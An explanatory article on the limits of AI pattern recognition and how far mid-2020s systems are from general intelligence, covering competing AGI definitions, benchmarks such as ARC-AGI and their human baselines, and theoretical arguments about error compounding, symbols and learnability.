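# The limits of AI in identifying patterns, and its distance from general intelligence in the mid-2020s

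## What general intelligence means and how distance from it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Between 2023 and 2026 many researchers tried to measure how far existing systems were from it, but by late 2026 the measurements had become hard to interpret. AI systems had contributed to computer-checked work on two of the most famous questions in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis. The same generation of systems still made mistakes on pictures that most people understand easily. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compared the mathematics with two test questions they had written at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One was to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam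 rising from them, and the other was to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these wrong, while people typically needed about a minute for a visual question of this sort.

### Three senses of pattern identification

Proving a theorem and counting mugs both depend on finding regularities, but "identifying a pattern" covers several abilities. One is recognising a known category, as when someone sees an unfamiliar breed of dog and knows that it is a dog. Another is rule induction, which means working out a new rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. A new shop assistant does this by watching three parcels go out, noticing that only the ones going abroad get a blue label, and labelling the fourth correctly. A third is discovery by acting. A hotel guest with an unfamiliar shower turns one tap, gets cold water, tries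 the other, and soon has a working theory of the controls without anyone explaining them.

These cases differ in where the evidence comes from. In the dog example, nearly all of it comes from years of earlier experience. The shop assistant has the evidence in view and must find what matters in it. The hotel guest has no evidence until somebody turns a tap, so the guest must also decide what to try. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the three as separate abilities: image recognition, induction and adaptation. Its adaptation tasks require a system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether each guess was right.

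### Language models and "mere pattern matching"

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text. A training program feeds the network a passage cut into short pieces, or tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, recall a New York Times demonstration with a very small model that an ordinary laptop could train. As training progressed, the model's output went from random characters to jumbled English words and then to mostly grammatical lines of Star Trek dialogue. Developers usually then train a model further to make it useful.

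A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned to work through intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science, to the extra computing power used for those steps. The steps also matter on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped such questions in fours (a question and three close variants) and estimated how often a model would get all four right on all four tries at each. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was 8.0% with no intermediate steps and 44.7% at high effort. This measures what a model does every time, while most published scores are closer to the best it can do.

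Critics often call what LLMs do "mere pattern matching", meaning that a model gives an answer because the question resembles text in its training data, without working out what the question requires. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives a standard illustration in which a model completes a story about a knocked-over glass with "breaks" because the words "glass" and "break" often appear together, not because it represents fragile objects and hard floors. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) makes the case more formally by treating a language model as a Markov kernel of finite order, a fixed rule that takes a limited stretch of preceding text and returns probabilities for the next token. Such a rule can reproduce the regularities of sound arguments, but it does not guarantee that its outputs are logically consistent.

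*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested nine models on 30 popular riddles and on versions with a few words changed to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, where nearly all their errors came from supplying a trick that was no longer there. A hundred people did the opposite, averaging 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Memory seems to explain much of the models' result, since the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version. The models ran without extended reasoning, so their scores describe quick answers. Even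 then, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the literal reading when the trick was gone.

Some critics dispute the word "mere". Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people short everyday scenarios, and the participants were right only 71% of the time, with errors that depended on details that should not have mattered. They did well when the soup was on the stove and somebody turned the stove on, but often failed when the soup was on the table, where it would get colder even with the stove on. One mid-sized model, Gemma 4 12B, did poorly on the same categories, and its resemblance to people came mainly from neurons that respond to specific content and less from those that respond to abstract structure. But GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 90%, well above the human participants, and resembled them less.

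Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence. One of their examples is *The Gostak*, a text adventure game in an invented vocabulary, where a player must make sense of lines such as "gitches frike and duscats glake". Without web access, models could not define the words when asked. After playing for a while, they began to work out roughly correct meanings, discovering them by acting in the game. The two have published demonstrations of this kind but not yet the full experimental results.

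### Benchmarks, human baselines and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. Once the best systems all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers need a new one to tell those systems apart.

The human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on who takes the test and which questions are kept. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators or web search. They answered 80.3% correctly. The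 team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with groups of questions that contained ambiguities or other faults. On the remaining 136 questions, the human score was 90.8%. Each candidate question also had to be one that at least one AI model had got wrong at least once. The exam is therefore useful for finding weak spots in models but poorly suited to judging how an average person compares with an average model overall.

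Scores on exams written for people may also be a poor guide to a machine's abilities. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably do many things that the exam didn't test, and examiners rely on this. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the same may not be true of a machine with the same score. Scores are even less reliable if the training data contained test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Fascendini and colleagues checked for it by giving each model the first 40% of every riddle, and found that models could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. To prevent contamination, Burnell and colleagues want test items to stay private.

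Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues compare the effect to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and people will use the system whole. Kelly and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Burnell paper, allowed no tools in their exam so that the results would reflect the model alone. Two scores reported for the same model may therefore measure different things.

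### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies to describe systems that would rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Few people noticed, and the term spread through a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he asked friends for a less controversial title "in 2002 or so", and that Shane Legg, an AI researcher who did not know of Gubrud's article, suggested the phrase. (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) The term appealed to researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks, such as playing chess, as IBM's Deep Blue did. According to Mitchell, most definitions later dropped physical work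 when it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects.

### Four definitions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, applies this definition in its *ARC-AGI Series*, where an AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. By this definition, a high score alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to be skilled at almost any task.

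Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, not the combined expertise of all educated adults. They use a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide general intelligence into ten components worth 10% each, and count a score of 100% as AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The company's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports.) The charter's definition relies on economic value, a measure that exists outside any laboratory. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that it may miss abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence.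 The definition also seems to require that somebody put the system to work, which law or custom could prevent however capable the system was.

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed grades in place of a single threshold. Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) through these five:

- emerging, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- competent, at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question
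- expert, at least the 90th percentile
- exceptional, at least the 99th percentile ("virtuoso" in the original wording)
- superhuman, better than everyone

They grade breadth separately, as narrow or general. They also grade autonomy on another scale, since people may choose to keep a capable system under close control. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser illustrates why breadth and level should be graded separately by comparing pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate.

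Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that neither machines nor people have it. Different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. This objection is stronger against a single overall score than against a profile that reports each ability separately.

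The same system can meet one definition of general intelligence and fail another. Suppose a company sells an AI office worker that does bookkeeping, contracts, programming and customer correspondence better than most people in those jobs, and runs for weeks without supervision. Its developers trained it on millions of examples of each kind of work and then froze it, so it retains nothing from one client to the next. If jobs like these make up most economically valuable work, the system meets OpenAI's definition. It fails the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, because it would get none of the ten points for storing new memories and could not score above 90%. It is even further from meeting ARC Prize's standard, because it needed millions of examples to learn work that a human trainee learns in weeks on the job. Its place among the Google DeepMind levels is arguable. It may well be competent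 at most tasks, but Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, and they did not fix how many tasks a system must pass. Conversely, a machine that could learn any trade as fast as a person, but had not yet learned one, would meet ARC Prize's standard and fail OpenAI's.

### Three meanings of distance

Distance from AGI can be measured as the gap between a model's score and 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%, which left a gap of 43 points. OpenAI has since released several newer models. The researchers weighted each area equally to favour breadth, so a point in mathematics counts the same as a point in memory, even if one is far harder to gain.

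Distance from general intelligence can also mean a list of missing abilities. ARC Prize (2025) measures the gap as the set of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and would declare AGI when nobody can find any more of them. GPT-5's total score was above half, with full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage. For someone who thinks that no mind can be general without lasting memories, that total is little evidence that the model is close to general intelligence.

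Distance from AGI can also mean the number of years until it is built. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of "close". Converting a score into a date requires assuming a rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, so at a steady rate the remaining 43 points would take another three to four years. But both models scored zero for memory storage, so their results give no rate to extrapolate for that ability.

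## Theoretical arguments about what learning from patterns can reach

Extrapolating from GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores to 100% assumes that nothing in the underlying method will stop the rise. Critics have variously argued that the method will stop it, because networks that learn from examples need too many of them, accumulate errors, lack symbols, or face a learning problem too hard for any computer. Some defenders counter that a system that predicts text well enough must already have learned a good deal about the world the text describes.

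### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The definition starts from the premise that developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or prior knowledge, as when a programmer writes expert knowledge of chess into a system by hand. Even if such a system plays chess very well, its play is little guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar game.

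The formal definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* uses algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any task, Chollet considers the shortest program that performs the task to a required standard, and measures everything else relative to that program's length:

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to learn the task.
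- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. Data with no bearing on the task count for nothing, and neither does anything the system has already absorbed. A slow learner runs up more experience, because the same lesson is still news the tenth time.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the shortest program fitting the training examples leaves out. It is near zero when the test resembles the examples and high when the test contains surprises.

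Ignoring some weights, a system's score on one task is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Its intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two systems learn the same card game to the same standard, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. The second needs experience of 1.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. Judged on this game alone, the first is four times as intelligent by this measure, even though both play equally well.

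Nobody can calculate such scores for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. In practice, the definition guides the design of tests, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles. The definition is also a choice about what to call intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The definition leaves out, for example, the intelligence of a doctor who is slow to learn new software but diagnoses rare diseases well.

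In arguing against relying on neural networks, Chollet also claims that they generalise by interpolation. On this view, training fits a smooth surface through the examples, and the network handles a new case by reading off the surface near similar examples. The examples are similar in the network's internal representation rather than in the raw data. A point between two cats in that representation may well be another cat, whereas averaging two cat photographs pixel by pixel produces a blur. If networks generalise only in this way, they need training examples near every case they will have to handle, and they will fail on truly new kinds of problem.

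The best reply is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt with no further training. Given a few example inputs and outputs from an invented task, a model will often handle the next input correctly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called this especially meaningful for general AI, because it extends a model's range from tasks in the training data to any task that somebody can describe. In-context learning rules out the crudest version of Chollet's claim, that a trained network can only repeat the skills it was trained for, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one. If the training data contained thousands of tasks much like the "new" one, the generalisation difficulty was low, and the quick learning was less impressive than it looked.

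### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made a different argument against autoregressive models, which produce an answer one token at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer "outside of the set of correct answers", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the argument. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n.

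With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the probability is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. At 5,000 tokens it is below 1%. Reducing e tenfold only delays the decline, since the probability again falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but said that only a non-autoregressive model could solve the problem.

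The slide openly assumed that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra but points out that the argument also assumes that no error is recoverable.

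The result is very different if a system can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, as before, but then has a 2% chance per step of correcting it. The probability that the system is on track levels off at 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95%, however many steps it takes. Reasoning models can make such corrections in their intermediate steps, before they give an answer. Software that checks each step, such as a proof checker, makes mistakes easier to catch.

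A model can also become more accurate by solving a problem several times and choosing the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites this method, called self-consistency, which raised one model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. The method works when the errors differ between attempts, but it helps much less when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then tends to fail in the same way.

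Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute the idea that every token carries the same risk. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, can derail an answer, and that the rest become almost error-free as context builds up. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are safe, the answer is right about 40% of the time, hardly better than before. In longer answers, accuracy depends on how the number of key tokens grows. An answer of 10,000 tokens is still right about 40% of the time if the number stays at 90, but only about 6% of the time if it grows with the square root of length, and about 0.01% of the time if it grows in proportion to length.

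Their case therefore depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the length of the text, which they hypothesise but do not measure. In the most direct measurement they cite, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If that share stayed constant as texts got longer, the number of key tokens would grow in proportion to length, and LeCun's exponential decline would return.

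Errors that depend on each other can do more damage than independent ones. Models learn from text written by people, but in use they continue their own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this effect in language generation and found that errors accumulated. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with one right answer at each step. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences and then dropped to zero around a characteristic length, faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of how this could happen but does not fit it to data. For instance, if each earlier error adds half a percentage point to the risk at every later step, a failure rate of 0.1% at the first step grows to about 1.2% by step 500.

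So the formula describes a system that never revises its work, and few systems now fit that description well. Whether a system levels off or collapses on long tasks depends on how often it catches its own mistakes. It may catch them often in programming, where tests fail visibly, and rarely in work where nothing signals an error.

### Symbols and world models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that some of those mistakes have a deeper cause. A rule such as "bishops move diagonally" applies to every bishop, even in a position nobody has ever played. Marcus holds that to follow such a rule reliably, a system needs explicit symbols, which rules can operate on regardless of what the symbols stand for. It also needs a world model, an internal record of what exists and how it changes. In his view, networks that learn from text acquire statistical associations instead, so general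 intelligence will require something more. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quote him as writing, "We must have the machinery of symbol manipulation in our toolkit".

Chess is a common example because a model can recite the rules and still break them. After GPT-5's release in 2025, Marcus reported that it still had trouble following the rules. That December, he said that language models lacked world models and would probably never deliver what their developers had promised, although AGI built in another way might (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

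One reply is that people don't meet this standard either. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* argues that humans have messy habits of thought which, at best, approximate a tidy model of the world. If so, an AI model's errors show that its approximation is poor, and more training might improve it. This somewhat weakens the case for inferring from a few silly mistakes that a faculty is missing. But it doesn't explain why a system that has read far more about chess than any grandmaster makes moves that a careful beginner would not.

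Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that networks can learn symbolic representations without anyone building them in. They also distinguish prescriptive critics, who say a general intelligence must contain certain parts, such as symbols, whatever its abilities, from empirical critics, who predict that systems without those parts will fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the prescriptive criticism because passing a good test should be enough, and they think a system that passes such a test refutes the empirical criticism.

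In 2026 both camps found support in the same system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Marcus called this kind of behaviour "extraordinarily vindicating" in a post quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*.

This model's invention of a notation is good evidence for Marcus's view that symbols are useful, since a system that didn't need them would be unlikely to invent one. But it weakens the stronger claim that engineers must add symbolic machinery by hand, because the model learned to produce its symbols. It doesn't settle whether the model applies its rules reliably, just as a person can write out the rules of a new board game correctly and still forget one during play.

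Agüera y Arcas and Norvig overstate the opposite case when they write that a network can learn to approximate any computable function from examples. A network that computes a function may exist even if no feasible amount of training would find it. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data to protect it, are easy to compute, but they are designed so that no practical number of examples would help anyone predict the output for a new input.

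### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) concludes, roughly, that no amount of data would be enough if human behaviour were like a hash function in this respect. The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many samples as needed, without error or bias, from a distribution of situations paired with things that humans might do in them, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. The paper's theorem also assumes that thinking is a form of computation, so that some program with human-like behaviour exists, and it limits the size of the program that Ingenia may produce.

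The standard for success is very low. Suppose that in every situation 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like. A program choosing at random would then be right 1% of the time, and Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats 1% by a small margin. (Formally, both the chance of success and the margin must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large, where n is the length of a situation's description.) According to the theorem, even this is intractable, because the time and data required grow beyond anything a computer could supply as situations become more complex.

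The proof assumes that Ingenia has a fast method and derives a contradiction. In an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, strings of n bits each have a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. Ingenia could give the method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on fresh strings, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats guessing, the labels are predictable, and if not, they aren't. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that problem intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard, so the fast method cannot exist if those assumptions hold.

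Van Rooij's group concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual tests but wrong in an enormous number of situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language or perception, and argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building a mind in separate parts, because combining the parts would also be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the step where the strings go into Ingenia's method. The method is assumed to work on human behaviour, but the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can sample efficiently, and a method that works on human behaviour need not work on those labels. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that the proof does not use. For example, people playing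 chess mostly make legal moves, and people writing sentences mostly follow grammar.

If the proof worked, it would also rule out learning that is known to be possible. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection, and every step still follows. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a mid-grey, which is trivial. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every efficiently sampled pattern, but computer scientists already knew that some patterns are unlearnable.

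A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts the premise because human working memory is small. People usually need pen and paper to follow a long procedure, and if the data include what they wrote down, learning becomes easier. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. For instance, convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Perhaps no method suits human behaviour as well, but nobody has proved that.

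This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that intelligent action takes place in open-ended, non-ergodic environments, where past frequencies are a poor guide to what comes next. They conclude that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they attribute rising benchmark scores partly to contamination and flawed tests. Their premises may well rule out an exact simulation of a person, but they count less against the possibility of a machine that only has to cope as well as people do, since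 people also act in a world they cannot model exactly.

### Prediction, compression and understanding

The optimistic argument begins with a result about data compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Training a language model to predict text minimises the average number of bits per token, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more.

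Compressing data very well requires finding the process that generated them. Suppose a text contains thousands of multiplications of three-digit by two-digit numbers, such as 347 × 89 = 30,883. A model could memorise a table of all 81,000 products, or it could learn to multiply, which takes far less space and works for products missing from the text. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a general theory of induction, which bases predictions on every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. People who write describe events, pursue aims and reason about each other, so on this argument an ideal predictor of their writing would have to model those things too.

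Agüera y Arcas takes the idea furthest. According to the Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever it runs on, and that language models are really intelligent.

The weak point in this argument is that a trained predictor is not an ideal one. Training a model to predict text encourages it to understand the text, but unevenly, because training rewards average accuracy and most tokens are easy to predict from grammar and nearby words. One study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite compared prediction scores with performance on tasks. Scores on the 9% of tokens that depend on distant context tracked performance almost perfectly, while scores on the other 91% were essentially unrelated to it. A model can therefore become a much better predictor overall without improving where understanding matters. It can also rely on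 shortcuts that work on most of its training data, which reduces its need to understand. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, models supplied a familiar trick even after the researchers had removed it.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived by 2023 rests less on compression than on breadth. They list five ways in which models had become general:

- they covered any topic that people had written about online
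- they performed many kinds of task, from translation to customer support
- they handled images as well as text, and in some cases sound
- they worked in dozens of languages
- they could take on new tasks from instructions or a few examples

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable. They conceded that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but regarded these as flaws in a general system. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that the field had a long history of premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

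Much of this dispute is about how to define intelligence. The five kinds of breadth are strong evidence against calling a model narrow, but the first four are weak evidence of the efficient learning that Chollet's definition requires. How strongly the fifth supports such learning depends on how new the tasks were to the model.

### Questions for experiment

Experiments can distinguish between these positions by varying one thing at a time. To find out whether errors compound, researchers can give a system the same kind of task at increasing lengths. Accuracy declines exponentially if errors are independent and uncorrected, levels off if the system recovers from them, and collapses suddenly if each error makes others more likely. To test the claim about interpolation, researchers can keep the number of examples fixed while making the hidden rule less and less like anything in the training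 data. To test for a world model, they can change one rule halfway through a game and check whether the system updates everything that follows from it.

The intractability argument is harder to test because nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour to check machines against. But if van Rooij and colleagues are right, the gap between machines and people should widen as situations become more complex, and better training methods should not close it.

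## Puzzle tests of finding a new rule from a few examples

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence came with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to put the definition into practice. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. AI systems took five years to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-1, but less than two on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format that appeared in 2025. It is still unclear how much of that success came from working out new rules and how much from familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

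### The format and the human baselines

Each puzzle has a few examples, usually three, each a pair of input and output grids. The same hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver then gets a new input and has up to two attempts to produce the output grid, with the right dimensions and every cell correct. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that the puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that most children have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count.

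Here is a puzzle much easier than most. In the first example, the input is a row of three cells (blue, yellow, orange) and the output is a single yellow cell. In the second, the input is a row of five cells (light blue, dark red, green, red, orange) and the output is a single green cell. The rule "take the second cell" fits the first example but not the second, where the second cell is dark red. "Take the middle cell" fits both. The new input is red, light blue, yellow, so the answer is a single light blue cell.

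Contestants can download most of the puzzles, but the official scores come from hidden ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 240 hidden ones, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). Half of the hidden puzzles are "semi-private", meaning they have passed through AI companies' servers during tests of commercial models. The other half are private, and no company should have seen them. Contest entries run without internet access on four graphics cards and have twelve hours for all 240 puzzles. The puzzles contain about 340 test grids, which leaves roughly two minutes for each grid.

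The human baselines for ARC puzzles are easy to mistake for average scores. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but the average on a somewhat easier public set was 64% (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. Some people can therefore solve each puzzle without training, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people had failed could still qualify.

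### Program search, test-time training and o3

Program search dominated the first large public contest, held in 2020, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). A programmer wrote a list of basic operations, such as rotating a grid or filling an enclosed area, and a computer tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The search could not find long rules, because 100 operations can form 100 million sequences of four. It also failed whenever a puzzle needed an operation missing from the list. Scores rose slowly for several years.

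The best entry of 2024 scored about 54% with a language model that kept learning during the test. A model's internal numbers usually stay fixed after its developers finish training it. In test-time training, a program changes them a little for each puzzle. It first makes altered copies of the examples by rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping the colours. In the row puzzle above, a mirrored and recoloured row still has its answer in the middle, so the copies follow the same rule. The model then trains briefly on the copies, for instance by predicting the output of one example from the others, before it attempts the new input.

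In December 2024 Chollet and colleagues tested a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 100 semi-private puzzles. It scored 76% with less computation and 88% with more. The model was not eligible for the prize, but Chollet called its performance "a genuine breakthrough". Earlier language models had done badly on ARC, and o3 did not need a method built specially for the contest.

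### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

AI systems at first scored far lower on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2*, published by Chollet and colleagues in May 2025, reported that o3 scored 3% on the new test. In the contest that ended in November 2025, the best of 1,455 teams, NVARC, scored 24.03% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The team had extended the 2024 winner's test-time training and trained its model on many generated puzzles.

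Commercial models had overtaken the contest entries by then. According to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq used a refinement loop, the method ARC Prize regarded as the main advance of the year, to raise the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% without changing the model. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

In a refinement loop, a language model proposes many candidate rules, written as computer programs or as instructions in English. Software or another model checks each candidate against the examples, and the language model uses the results to write improved versions. The cycle continues until a candidate reproduces every example output. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) records that two independent developers, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, had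 used such loops to reach 29.4% and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Berman's candidates were in English and Pang's were in Python.

The loop works on these puzzles because every example comes with its answer, so errors are easy to detect. But a candidate can match every example and still be wrong. Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow, 7 for orange, 8 for light blue and 9 for dark red. In the row puzzle, the rule "output the second-smallest digit" correctly gives yellow for the first example and green for the second, but it wrongly gives yellow for the new input.

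By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Within weeks, four teams in the offline contest had passed the 85% target on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with 91.25%, almost four times the previous year's winning score.

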